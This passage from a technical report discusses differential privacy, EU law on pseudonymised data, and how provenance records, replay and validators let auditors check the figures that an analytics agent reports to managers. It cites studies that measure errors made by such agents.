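That range may be wide enough to protect the leaver, but rounding does not guarantee protection in every case. Another pair of answers involving the same person would give another range, and the true figure must lie in both. Rounding the average does not help if the agent also reports the exact total and the number of people.

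Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does offer a guarantee. The system adds random noise to each answer so that the result would be nearly as likely if any one person's data were missing. Let M be the procedure that produces the answer, D and D′ any two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S any set of possible answers. M is ε-differentially private if

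P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is almost no guarantee.

Suppose someone asks how many employees said in a survey that they plan to leave. One person can change this count by at most 1. To satisfy the definition, the system can add random noise from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The chance that this noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−εt), so at ε = 0.5 the noise is at most 6 in either direction in 95% of cases. A true count of 240 would usually come out between 234 and 246, which is accurate enough for most purposes, but a true count of 3 could come out as 8.

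Averages of pay need much more noise, because one person can change the total by a whole salary. If the system treats any pay above 150,000 as 150,000, the noise added to the total at ε = 1 is typically about 150,000. Dividing by a known headcount of eight gives an average that is typically off by nearly 19,000, compared with about 19 for 8,000 people.

The amount of noise the Seattle total needs depends on whether it must hide one call or one worker. Noise of about 6 is enough to hide a single call among 4,500. Hiding everything about one worker who might take up to 400 calls a month requires noise 400 times as large, or up to about 2,400 calls at ε = 0.5, which makes the total useless. Differential privacy therefore suits company-wide statistics much better than questions about one team.

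The privacy losses from separate answers about the same people add up. If the system answers one question at ε = 0.1 and another at ε = 0.3, the two together guarantee only ε = 0.4. The company therefore limits the total, and each query uses part of this limit, called the privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the system could answer ten counts at ε = 0.1 each or 100 counts at ε = 0.01 each. In 95% of cases, the noise in each answer would be at most about 30 with ten counts and about 300 with 100. Without a budget, an agent could reduce the noise about tenfold by requesting the same count 100 times and averaging the answers.

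A privacy budget is hard to apply to an agent that may run five queries to answer one question. If the company gives each manager a separate budget, managers can weaken the privacy guarantee by combining their answers. If they all share one, one curious manager can use it up. When a budget runs out, the system has to stop giving new answers or accept less protection. Repeating a stored answer uses none of the budget because it reveals nothing new.

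The guarantee holds whatever else the reader knows and however they combine the answers. It doesn't prevent conclusions about groups. If a large survey shows that night workers are unhappy, people may guess that May Jordan, a night worker, is unhappy, even if she never took part. The EDPB makes a similar distinction. To check whether an inference about John Smith depends on his data, it suggests producing the anonymised data again without his data. If the inference works equally well, it comes from the population at large.

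### Auditing a figure that is deliberately inexact

The protections that hide individuals also make the answer harder for a reader to check. The table compares these protections on the eight-person team, with pay capped at 150,000 and ε = 1 for each noisy average.

| Defence | What it proves | What a reader learns about the leaver's pay | Can the reader reproduce the figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size of five | No single answer covers fewer than five people | 68,000 exactly | Yes, except for hidden groups |
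| Overlap check | No two answers differ by only a few people | Nothing from the averages, because the agent refuses the second | Only with the same history of earlier queries |
| Rounding to the nearest 1,000 | Nothing in general | Between 60,500 and 75,500 | Yes, to the nearest 1,000 |
| Differential privacy | One person's data barely change the probability of any result | An estimate typically wrong by about 225,000 | No, because the noise differs each time |

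Replaying a noisy answer, which means running the recorded steps again, will give a different result even if both results are right, and the new noise uses more of the privacy budget. The system should therefore log the noisy figure it released, along with the query, the value of ε and the type of noise. A later reader can then check that the written answer quotes the figure correctly, but still can't tell whether the figure came from the right data.

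An auditor with permission to see the exact data can also compare the released count with the true one. If the true survey count is 240 and the system released 243 at ε = 0.5, noise could easily explain the difference. If it released 280, the auditor should look for a mistake, because noise alone would produce a gap that large only about twice in a billion attempts. Comparing the counts would not reveal a filter that wrongly excluded three people, since noise could have the same effect, but the auditor might notice the error in the recorded query.

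The company could also record the random seed, the starting value from which the software generated the noise, so that an auditor could reproduce the released figure exactly. Anyone else who obtained the seed could subtract the noise, so the company would have to keep the seed out of the provenance panel and protect it like a password. Similarly, when the system hides a group's figure, it could show ordinary readers that the figure was withheld and under which rule, while letting authorised auditors see the figure.

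The panel must not undo the protection. If it shows "488,000 across 8 people" beneath a noisy average, a reader can calculate the exact average. The log also collects answers that different people received at different times, so someone who can read all of it can subtract one total from another more easily than any single manager could.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data in EU law

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but it usually covers pseudonymised data. The EU's highest court considered the boundary between the two in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It passed some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Some contributors complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data,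 and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, agreed.

Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had a duty to inform people when it collected their comments, because it could identify them at that point. Whether Deloitte could identify them after receiving the comments did not affect that duty. The Court set aside a lower court's judgment in the SRB's favour and sent the case back. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's, as the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements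 and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes.

When a company sends W-19's records to a model vendor to process on its behalf, the records are still personal data for the vendor under the EDPB's guidelines, even if the vendor doesn't have the key. They are personal for the vendor because they are personal for the company, and the vendor has the legal duties of a processor. If the vendor decides for itself how and why to use the data, they are personal for the vendor only if it could realistically identify the workers, directly or with someone else's help. A contractual promise not to identify anyone can support technical protections but doesn't replace them. In either case, the company that holds the key must still treat its own copy as personal data.

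The EDPB applies the same reasoning to totals, which may be personal data if someone can realistically work out an individual's value from them. It proposes three tests for a dataset:

- No record contains a combination of values unique to one person.
- Nobody can link its records to other data about the same people.
- Nobody can use it to draw a meaningful conclusion about a specific person that depends on that person's data.

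Data that pass all three tests are safe to treat as anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis, because the people may still be unidentifiable. The pair of pay averages fails the last test for anyone who has both averages and knows who left. The EDPB also tells companies to keep records of how they anonymised data and tested the result, and not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people remain identifiable. An analytics product that shows codes such as W-19 should therefore not be labelled anonymous.

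These guidelines are a draft and may change after the public consultation, which ends on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026).

The GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed, although the European Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not necessarily be personal data just because someone could use it to identify a person. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, and negotiations on a final text could not begin until it did. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still listed the GDPR changes as planned in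 *Digitaler Omnibus*, its page on the package.

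## What a provenance record must contain

A figure's provenance is the data it came from and the steps that produced it. For the Seattle average of 430 seconds, that means October's phone records, the query that added them up and the division that followed.

A trace contains the material for provenance, but it also includes failed searches and results the agent never used, and it usually lists everything in time order. A step may use nothing from the steps before it, so *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agents' behaviour, leaves time order out of its list of provenance relations. The record needs an explicit link between the division and the totals it used.

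A citation names a source but doesn't show how the answer was calculated. "Source: phone system" would tell the manager where to look, but an answer calculated with the wrong time zone could have the same citation. The model's stated reasoning can't serve as provenance either, since a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a message it never mentions.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues classify the links in a record by how they arise. The software that runs the agent writes instrumented links as each step happens. A person or a model adds inferred links by examining the run afterwards. Declared links come from the agent's own account, and Wang and colleagues rate them the weakest. An instrumented log can show that the agent read a Slack message before it chose an endpoint, but finding out whether the message changed the choice takes an experiment, such as running the agent again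 without the message.

Software can sometimes reduce a trace to provenance automatically. Dahl (2026), in *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows*, describes a system in which a model works out an analysis on an empty database, and ordinary code then runs the analysis on the private data. Each step refers to earlier results by an identifier. If R is the set of steps that produced the chosen outputs, the software keeps

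K = R ∪ ancestors(R),

which means those steps and every earlier step they depend on. In one test, the model made 14 calls to prepare a table of chess games. Three failed and the outputs didn't need a fourth, so the software kept ten. This works only if the identifiers capture every dependency. If a model reads 4,500 in one result and types that number into its next call, the link between the two steps is lost.

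### Where, why and how

Database researchers have studied provenance since long before language models, and they distinguish three kinds. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains them with the database of an online travel portal, but a table of three calls can also illustrate them.

| Row | Worker | Handling time |
|---|---|---|
| a | W-19 | 420 seconds |
| b | W-07 | 430 seconds |
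| c | W-19 | 440 seconds |

Suppose a query asks which workers took calls. It returns W-07 and W-19.

- **Where-provenance** gives the cells from which the query copied a value. The query copied "W-19" from the worker column of rows a and c.
- **Why-provenance** gives the sets of rows that are enough to put a value in the result. For W-19, either {a} or {c} is enough.
- **How-provenance** gives a formula for the way the query combined the rows. A plus sign joins alternatives and a multiplication sign joins rows that the query used together. For W-19 the formula is a + c. If the query also looked up the worker's name in row s of a staff table, the formula would be a × s + c × s.

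The formula makes it easy to work out the effect of deleting a row. If row a is a mistake, setting a to 0 leaves c, so W-19 stays in the list.

An average needs how-provenance. The average of the three calls is 430 seconds, which is also the value in row b, but the query calculated the figure and didn't copy it from there. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, extended the formulas to totals by attaching each row's label to its value:

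total = a ⊗ 420 + b ⊗ 430 + c ⊗ 440

With each row present once, the total is 1,290 seconds and the count, a + b + c, is 3. If the company discovers that call c never took place, it can set c to 0 and get a total of 850 seconds, a count of 2 and an average of 425 seconds without rerunning the query. The formula needs only one term per row, whereas listing the total for every possible combination of deleted rows would take 8 entries for three rows and 2^4,500 for Seattle's calls. The method works for operations in which the order and grouping of the values don't matter. These include sums and counts but not averages, so a record should keep the total and the count separately.

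A record for 4,500 calls doesn't have to list them. If it contains the query's filters and identifies the exact state of the data, software can find the same rows again. But it has to contain the query that actually ran, because Cheney and colleagues show that two queries can return identical results on any data and still have different provenance. One query might take a team's name from the phone records and another from the staff directory, which matters if somebody later finds an error in the directory.

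### W3C PROV and logs of tool calls

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance, in 2013. It has three main terms. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or generates data, and an agent is a person or program responsible for an activity. In the Seattle example, the phone records are an entity. The call to the endpoint is an activity that used them and generated another entity, the two totals. The division is an activity that used the totals and generated the 430 seconds. The manager and the analytics agent are both agents in PROV's sense.

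PROV has no terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds AI agents as a type of agent, tool executions and model invocations as types of activity, and prompts and responses as types of entity. Each model invocation uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, and the record includes the model's name, provider and settings. The record also links each tool execution to any model invocation that informed it. An investigator can follow these links backwards from a wrong answer to the prompt that led to it, or forwards from a wrong figure to every later answer that used it.

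The software captures these records with code around each tool and model call, so the record doesn't depend on text the model generates about its own actions. The preliminary evaluation shows how the records would fit together in an automated 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but it doesn't measure how often they are complete. The first version saved only the agent's identifier and name, although the vocabulary can also represent the versions of the agent's tools.

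There is no single agreed format for logging an agent's tool calls, and Wang and colleagues list a unified one among the field's open problems. OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, describes a run as a trace made up of spans, each a timed record of one operation. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, print a sample message from a chemistry project that follows an extension of PROV. It contains:

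- identifiers for the task, the workflow and the wider campaign
- the inputs the task used and the outputs it generated
- the start and end times, and whether the task finished
- the computer that ran the task and the load on its processor.

This kind of log would capture the Seattle endpoint's inputs and totals. The wrapper can also use the workflow identifier to link the calls that serve one question, since the Model Context Protocol has no sessions. But general formats like this one have no standard fields for the manager's permissions, the version of the handling-time definition or the state of the phone records, so the company has to add them.

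### The record for the Seattle answer

The table sets out a full record for the Seattle example. The identifiers, versions and times are invented, like the figures.

| Field | Content | Audit question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | run-58213, shared by every call | Which calls produced this answer? |
| Question | The manager's exact words, and any clarification | Did the agent answer what the manager asked? |
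| Asker and permissions | Seattle support manager, limited to the team's own calls | Could this person see these data, and did a rule narrow the result? |
| Endpoint | metrics/handle_time, version 2.4 | Did the agent use the approved source, and which code ran? |
| Parameters | Group 2071 (Seattle phone support), 1 October to 1 November 2026 with the last day excluded, Pacific time | Did the agent use the right team and period? |
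| Metric definition | Handling time, version 3: conversation, hold and notes, per call | Did the endpoint use the formula in force at the time? |
| Data snapshot | Phone records as of 6 a.m. on 2 November 2026 | If the figure differs today, did the data change? |
| Result | 1,935,000 seconds over 4,500 calls | Did the calculation start from the figures that the endpoint returned? |
| Calculation | 1,935,000 / 4,500 = 430 seconds, run in code | Is the arithmetic right? |
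| Redactions | Totals only, no individual calls returned; redaction rules version 7 | Did personal data reach the model, and could redaction have changed the figure? |
| Model | Name and version of the model and of its instructions | Which other answers might have the same fault? |
| Final text | "The Seattle support team's average handling time in October 2026 was 7 minutes 10 seconds." | Did the manager receive the figure that the system calculated? |

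The record should include permissions because row-level security can limit a question about the whole company to data from Seattle, and the endpoint, dates and arithmetic would not reveal this. Redaction can also change a figure, for example when two workers share a code. The auditor therefore needs to know which rules applied and, for pseudonymised data, may need access to the table that links codes to people.

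The record needs a separate field for the answer's final text because the model may reproduce a correct result inaccurately. Someone still has to compare that text with the figures and judge whether the recorded method suits the question.

Numbers stored without such fields can be hard to trace, as Penkov and Shen (2026) found in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*. Their materials laboratory had a digital notebook that stored measured values next to instrument files but didn't link each value to its file. They checked 26 values that people had typed in. The notebook's file-reading software reproduced 13 of them, gave a different number for 4 and had no equivalent for the other 9. In one case the notebook gave a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but rereading the stored file gave 8.97. The notebook hadn't recorded the software's version or which measurements the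 researcher had selected, and 62% of its files had no content hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The database alone therefore could not show whether the file, the software or the selection had changed. The notebook also contained unit errors, including a coating thickness recorded as 319.4 metres.

After a redesign, the notebook can store a source with each value. For a measurement, this is the file, the version of the software that read it and any selection the researcher made. For a calculated value, it is a registered formula with its version and inputs. The server runs that formula itself instead of accepting a number from a language-model agent. For example, it calculates the wear rate of a coating as

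K = A / (2FN),

where A is the average cross-section of the worn track, F the force and N the number of cycles. Language-model agents then recorded two new studies with 46 values, all with a source. A separate script, which didn't use the notebook's file-reading software, closely reproduced 44 of the values from the raw files. The other two differed by up to 10%, because the script used a simpler method to choose which part of the data to measure. This was a small test by the system's own developers, but the same arrangement would suit the Seattle figure. The endpoint, or a calculator behind the wrapper, would divide the seconds by the calls, and the agent would only pass on the result.

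### Replay

Replay means running the recorded calls and calculations again to see whether they give the same figure. Dahl distinguishes two kinds of replay, neither of which uses a language model. An exact replay uses the same inputs. In a parameterised replay, the user changes an input, such as the month from October to September, and leaves every other step the same.

Replay checks the answer that the manager received. Asking the agent the same question again, which *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) calls regeneration, measures how consistent the agent is, because the model might write a different query and get a different result. The paper evaluates a small analytics agent, and its published code replays the evaluation from saved model outputs, rebuilding every table and figure exactly without calling a model.

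Some values vary between runs, even in ordinary code. The evaluation in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* included a cost based on running time, which varied slightly with each recalculation, so the researchers measured it once and saved it as data. Answers with deliberately added noise also need to be computed once and saved.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a compromise between replay and regeneration, in which a new model receives the tool results recorded for an old one. A company could use this to see whether an upgrade would change the conclusions of past analyses, without querying any live system. However, if the new model makes a tool call that the old one never made, there is no recorded result for it.

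A replay can also give a different figure when the original answer was right. Suppose a failed upload kept 100 October calls, averaging 660 seconds each, out of the phone system until 5 November. Over the winter, the company also decides that handling time should no longer include notes, which take 90 seconds per call. An auditor who repeats the endpoint call in the spring gets 345 seconds instead of 430. If the record identifies the snapshot and the definition, and the company has kept both, the auditor can separate the two causes:

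| Definition | Phone records | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3, with notes | As of 2 November | 1,935,000 / 4,500 | 430 seconds |
| Version 3, with notes | Spring | 2,001,000 / 4,600 | 435 seconds |
| Version 4, without notes | Spring | 1,587,000 / 4,600 | 345 seconds |

The late calls added 5 seconds, and the new definition removed 90 seconds. The agent made no mistake, although the manager might want to know about the late calls.

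Penkov and Shen's notebook makes a similar comparison automatically. Its "drift check" rereads each file, recalculates each formula and reports whether the value has changed. For values that depend on a researcher's selection, it also distinguishes a changed file from a changed selection. But the notebook overwrites old values when someone edits them, so it cannot restore the earlier number even when it detects a change.

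A business database that overwrites its records has the same weakness. The company can keep dated copies of the data, use a database that can answer queries as of an earlier time, or save only the endpoint's response. The last option takes almost no space, but an auditor can then replay only the division and has to trust that the endpoint added up the 4,500 calls correctly.

Reproducing an answer takes the original code as well as the data. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes software that saves every value and operation in a calculation to one file. The file needs no outside data, but replaying a calculation that uses custom functions requires those functions to be installed. The Seattle record includes the endpoint's version for this reason, and the company has to keep that version of the code.

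Arithmetic inside the model is the hardest step to replay. When code divides 1,935,000 by 4,500, anyone can read the operation and rerun it with the same result. A language model produces the digits of "430" the way it produces words, by choosing likely continuations of the text, and there may be no separate division to record. Even when developers make a model always choose the most likely continuation, its output isn't fully repeatable. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) used this setting in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* and ran each test question 50 times. The exact wording differed about 1% to 7% of the time, partly because of rounding in the hardware, but the meaning almost always stayed the same.

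A model asked again would probably write 430 again, but it might also repeat a wrong number. An auditor can confirm the figure by dividing the two totals, but this doesn't show how the model reached it. This matters more in longer calculations. If the model gives an average across six teams and the auditor gets another number, the auditor can't tell whether the model left out a team, gave each team equal weight or miscalculated. A wrapper that sends all arithmetic to a calculator tool avoids the problem, provided the final answer uses the tool's result.

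### Sources that the model names

When an answer comes from an endpoint, the wrapper can record the source completely. This is harder when the answer comes from free text. If a manager asks why handling time rose and the agent reads 40 comments, the wrapper can log all 40, but it can't determine which ones the agent based its answer on. A simple solution is to ask the model which comments it used.

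Lin and colleagues tested how well a model can identify the sentences in a document that contributed to its answer. They took 500 pairs of questions and documents from each of five collections, covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medical research. A model first answered each question from the full document. They then gave it the question, its answer and the document with numbered sentences, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. To check its choice, they asked the original question again with only those sentences. The sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash.

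These models are old, and current ones would probably choose better. The test is also stricter than some readers need. An excerpt can fail because the model can no longer identify which company a sentence is about, even though this would be obvious to a person reading the company's own report.

Their remedy is to accept a set of sentences as provenance only if the model gives an equivalent answer when it reads those sentences instead of the whole document. Let T be the document, Q the question and L(T, Q) the model's answer. A set of sentences P from T is verifiable provenance if L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q). It is minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer.

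For documents of about 9,000 tokens, finding a minimal selection of sentences by removing one at a time took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original answer. A program called BLIP first divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks in that order until the model gives the same answer, switching to a binary search if it needs many blocks. It then removes sentences from the selection in batches, doubling the batch size as long as the answer stays the same, and repeats this until it can remove nothing more.

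The resulting excerpts contained 3% to 11% of the text, and finding them cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question. All of them reproduced the answer, because BLIP rejects any that don't. But when two answers differ in wording, another language model decides whether they are equivalent. In a separate test on pairs of sentences, such judgments were right about 94% of the time.

Lin and colleagues also tried questions about tables, for which they knew the right rows. BLIP's selection always included those rows, and it contained no others for 96% to 100% of questions in each group. When the models named rows themselves, they got exactly the right set for 58% to 83% of questions.

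This method suits a question such as "Which customer complained about an outage?" but not averages. Lin and colleagues note that the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so the number 3 alone reproduces the answer. In the three-call table, row b alone would count as the complete provenance of the 430-second average. For calculations on structured data, Lin and colleagues recommend having the model write a database query and relying on the older kinds of provenance. If the original answer is wrong, BLIP will find a short passage that leads the model to the same wrong answer. The passage can help a reader notice the mistake, but it doesn't support the answer.

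Models can cite sources reliably when the task is simple. In two studies that Penkov and Shen examined, language-model agents wrote the name of the source file next to every number they reported, and the numbers matched the files in every spot check. These notes were free text, so software could not use them to find or recheck a value. The redesigned notebook has fixed fields where an agent can name its source, and it requires the file to belong to the same branch of the project. The drift check can then reread the file, so the company no longer has to rely on the agent's claim.

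### What existing panels show

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) presents one of the more detailed provenance panels described so far. Its agent answers questions about seven years of notices in Switzerland's official commercial gazette. Under each answer, the user can open a list of the agent's tool calls, which shows the tool used, the arguments, whether the call succeeded and the records it returned.

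One example is a request for the ten largest crypto companies in Zürich by capital. The panel shows a single call to a ranking tool, with the city, the keyword "crypto", a limit of ten, and nominal capital as the measure. From this, a reader can see that the agent searched by keyword, so it may have missed crypto companies whose records don't contain the word. The call returned seven records, which the panel displays in full.

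The answer also includes a note that the agent "filtered out 3 partial matches", but the panel shows no filtering step. A reader can't tell from the displayed calls which three records the note refers to, what rule the agent applied or whether it removed anything. If the agent had to filter records with a tool, the panel would list that step alongside the retrieval calls.

The displayed calls also start at the database, so they omit any provenance from before the data was stored. A language model extracted 718,736 of the people and companies in the database from the free text of notices, reading only the first 2,000 characters of each notice. If it missed a creditor named later in a long bankruptcy notice, the panel would correctly report that a search for that creditor found nothing. An auditor would also need a record of the extraction to trace the omission. Capozzi and Helbing write that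 the interface "does not make the agent intrinsically trustworthy".

The companies that describe their own analytics agents show users less than this, or different information. OpenAI's internal agent links to query results, which are instrumented, and shows a summary of steps beside them. If the model writes that summary, it is only declared and could differ from the query that ran. Splunk logs a count of replaced values, which covers part of the redaction field, but the log is for administrators.

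On the Seattle answer, Anthropic's footer would show the manager that the figure came from a defined metric, how old the data were, and whom to ask about them. It wouldn't give the period the query covered or its time zone, so the footer would be the same whether the agent had used Pacific time or UTC.

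## Whether the written answer follows from the logged steps, and whether the steps were right

An auditor reading a provenance record has to determine whether the logged calls happened, whether the written answer follows from their results, and whether the method was right for the question.

By itself, a complete, unaltered log shows only whether the calls happened. A person or program must compare the answer with the logged results to determine whether it follows from them. An auditor also needs a standard from outside the log, such as the company's metric definition, to judge the method.

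A written answer can fail to follow from the logged steps even when every step is correct. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial agent that worked out how lower interest rates would affect Citibank's pension expense. It calculated −27 + 21 = −6, in millions of dollars, but reported a $6 million increase.

### Sixty test calls

Errors of method are harder to see. Suppose the Portland manager asks for the team's average handling time in October 2026. The agent chooses a general endpoint for call totals, which returns 412 calls and 2,884 minutes, and divides:

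2,884 / 412 = 7.0 minutes.

The company's definition of handling time excludes internal test calls. Engineers use Portland's lines for testing, and October's 412 calls include 60 test calls that lasted 68 minutes in total. (Seattle's lines had none, so its figure is unaffected.) The right calculation is

(2,884 − 68) / (412 − 60) = 2,816 / 352 = 8.0 minutes.

The record can be complete even when the answer is wrong. A replay gives 7.0 every time, which matches the written answer. But if the manager expects 352 customer calls in November and allows 7 minutes for each, the schedule will cover 2,464 minutes of work instead of the 2,816 needed.

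Missing filters are a common fault. *EntSQL* (2026), a benchmark of business questions that depend on company knowledge, attributes 54.6% of failed cases to wrong filters, including missing required conditions. Another 14.4% used the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit.

An auditor needs the text of the definition to notice the missing filter, and some way to recognise a test call in the phone data, such as a list of internal numbers. An independent figure also helps. If the operations team's monthly report gives 352 calls for Portland, the auditor has a reason to question the 412 in the record. The test calls averaged 68 seconds, so a chart of call lengths would show a cluster of very short calls. But if the endpoint returns only totals to protect individuals, the record contains no call lengths, and the auditor needs permission to query the phone system separately.

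### Thumbtack's study

Kolli and colleagues, who work at the online marketplace Thumbtack, studied 300 runs to measure how often an agent fails in each of these ways. They compared two configurations, which they call Fast and Reasoning.

The standard is a "golden answer", which describes the expected method as well as the result. It can specify required and prohibited tables, dates, filters, steps of the breakdown, an acceptable range for each number, and claims that the answer must not make. The expert responsible for the relevant part of the business drafted each one, and a second analyst approved it. This took a few hours per question, and only the ten finance questions had complete golden answers.

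| Measure | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up early | 73% of runs | 0% |
| Answered with real data | 21% of runs | 73% |
| Answer contradicted the agent's own query | 5.3% of runs | 7.3% |
| Answer contained an implausible number | 2.0% of runs | 10.7% |
| Changed its tables or its reading of the question between runs | 21 of 50 questions | 41 of 50 |
| Stable across all three runs | 0 of 50 questions | 1 of 50 |

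The Reasoning configuration is clearly more useful than Fast, although it has higher rates of contradictions and implausible numbers. Fast avoided many errors by not answering. It used real data in only about a fifth of its runs, so the share of its answers that contradicted its queries may well have been higher than Reasoning's.

Checking only the final number can miss errors in the steps, as in the revenue comparison described earlier. The agent's headline figures were within about 0.3% of the golden answer, and its monthly trends were also close, but it had used the wrong table and skipped the required breakdown. It also left out the checks that Thumbtack's experts expect on the likely reasons for a change.

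An error of even 0.3% is reason to fail an answer, because two tables that nearly match this quarter may diverge in the next, for example if only one of them includes a new product. Without the breakdown, a reader also can't tell whether the company completed fewer projects or earned less from each one, which would call for different responses.

Kolli and colleagues don't name the models, so nobody outside the company can tell how current models would compare with them. They also didn't measure how closely two experts would agree on a golden answer. The 41 unstable questions are a minimum, because a fourth run might have revealed more.

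### Matching every number to a logged value

Software can partly check an answer against its log. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), the model tags each number with the identifier of a stored value, and the interface checks whether the number matches that value under a rounding rule. In the paper's example, the stored value is the Philippines' GDP growth of 5.7% in 2024. If the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, "6" passes. A number without an identifier gets no verification mark, even if it is right.

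The identifier matters because a long log contains many numbers. If the software accepted any match, a wrong "7" in the answer could match the number of days in a week's report. With identifiers, the check should catch a miscopied figure. It would also mark Portland's 7.0 minutes as verified, because the logged division produced 7.0.

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of check leaves out. They asked agents 540 questions about documents filed with the US financial regulator and ran two checks on each number in the replies. The value check tested whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source, and the binding check tested whether the number described the right company or group, quantity, period, unit and scope.

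One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is one firm's holding. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed the value check on about 99% of their numbers, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 95%. Of the numbers that failed any check, 68% to 82% passed the value check but failed the binding check. When the question asked for a group's combined holding, about 91% of the numbers had the right value, but fewer than half had the right binding.

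These errors made up 5% to 15% of all checked numbers, though the exact rates depend heavily on the scoring software. When Zhu, White and colleagues fixed bugs in the software, Opus 5.5's pass rate on the binding check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change to its answers. The value check also compares a stated direction, such as a rise or a fall, only with the agent's own inputs. Of 350 numbers that passed the value check and described a change in a stated direction, 20 had the direction wrong, though all 20 failed the binding check.

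Rerunning the agent's calculations would catch even fewer errors. Guan and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of 190 wrong answers by financial agents. It attributed 76% to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 17% to a wrong definition or method, and only 1% to arithmetic or signs. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, but they are consistent with other studies, in which current models seldom miscalculate.

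### Refusing unsupported sentences

A stricter system could withhold any sentence that its evidence doesn't support. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) describes such a framework for corporate finance. It stores facts in a knowledge graph, which links each fact to a company, a period and a page in a source document. A version intended for companies checks the citations in each answer and refuses to answer if the evidence doesn't support a claim. Lunyakin did not test that version, so it is not known how many false sentences it stops or how many true ones it blocks.

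The measurements come from a separate experimental version, which answered 145 questions about company filings. Lunyakin compared it with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. A small open-weight model wrote the answers in both cases.

| Measure | Knowledge graph | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, by strict automatic scoring | 11.0% | 11.7% |
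| Match between cited and correct sources (F1, maximum 1) | 0.515 | 0.463 |
| Evidence from the wrong company | 0 of 426 items | 73 of 435 |
| Evidence from the wrong period | 20.5% | 23.0% |

The graph had no measurable effect on the accuracy of the answers. It modestly improved the citations, but a score near 0.5 means many were still wrong or missing.

The clearest benefit came from the graph system's fixed rule that rejects evidence about any company other than the one in the question. For a question about Amazon's 2019 net income, BM25 ranked a page from Nike's filing first, a mistake this rule prevents. The period is only one factor in the graph system's ranking, and for the same question it selected two items from 2017 alongside the right page. Lunyakin plans to make the period a fixed rule too. This suggests that an analytics agent's wrapper should enforce the team and dates instead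 of leaving them to a relevance score.

Even a working refusal rule would allow the answer "Portland's average handling time was 7.0 minutes", because the log supports it with a call, two totals and a division. These steps calculate a different quantity, but the rule could not detect that without the definition of average handling time.

### Asking the same question again

A company can also run each question several times and look for disagreement. At Thumbtack this would have flagged almost every question, so it is more useful for finding topics where the agent lacks clear guidance than for deciding which answers to release.

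Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. An agent that doesn't know about Portland's test calls may include them every time. In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two small models wrote queries from explicit business definitions, three times for each task. The results were grouped by model, metric and version of the definition. All three queries were wrong in 67 of the 144 groups. Results were mixed in another 65, so a single run would have given a misleading impression of those 65.

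### Checking the method against a definition

GROUND's validator, which rejects queries that lack a required filter, would have caught Portland's error if the company had listed a rule excluding test calls. Guan and colleagues built a validator for finished answers. A language model extracts the metric and the figures, with their periods and units, and quotes the evidence for each figure. Ordinary code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence, then checks the source, dates, units, arithmetic and formula. The validator accepts the answer if every applicable check passes, rejects it if it can prove a violation, and abstains if it lacks the evidence to decide.

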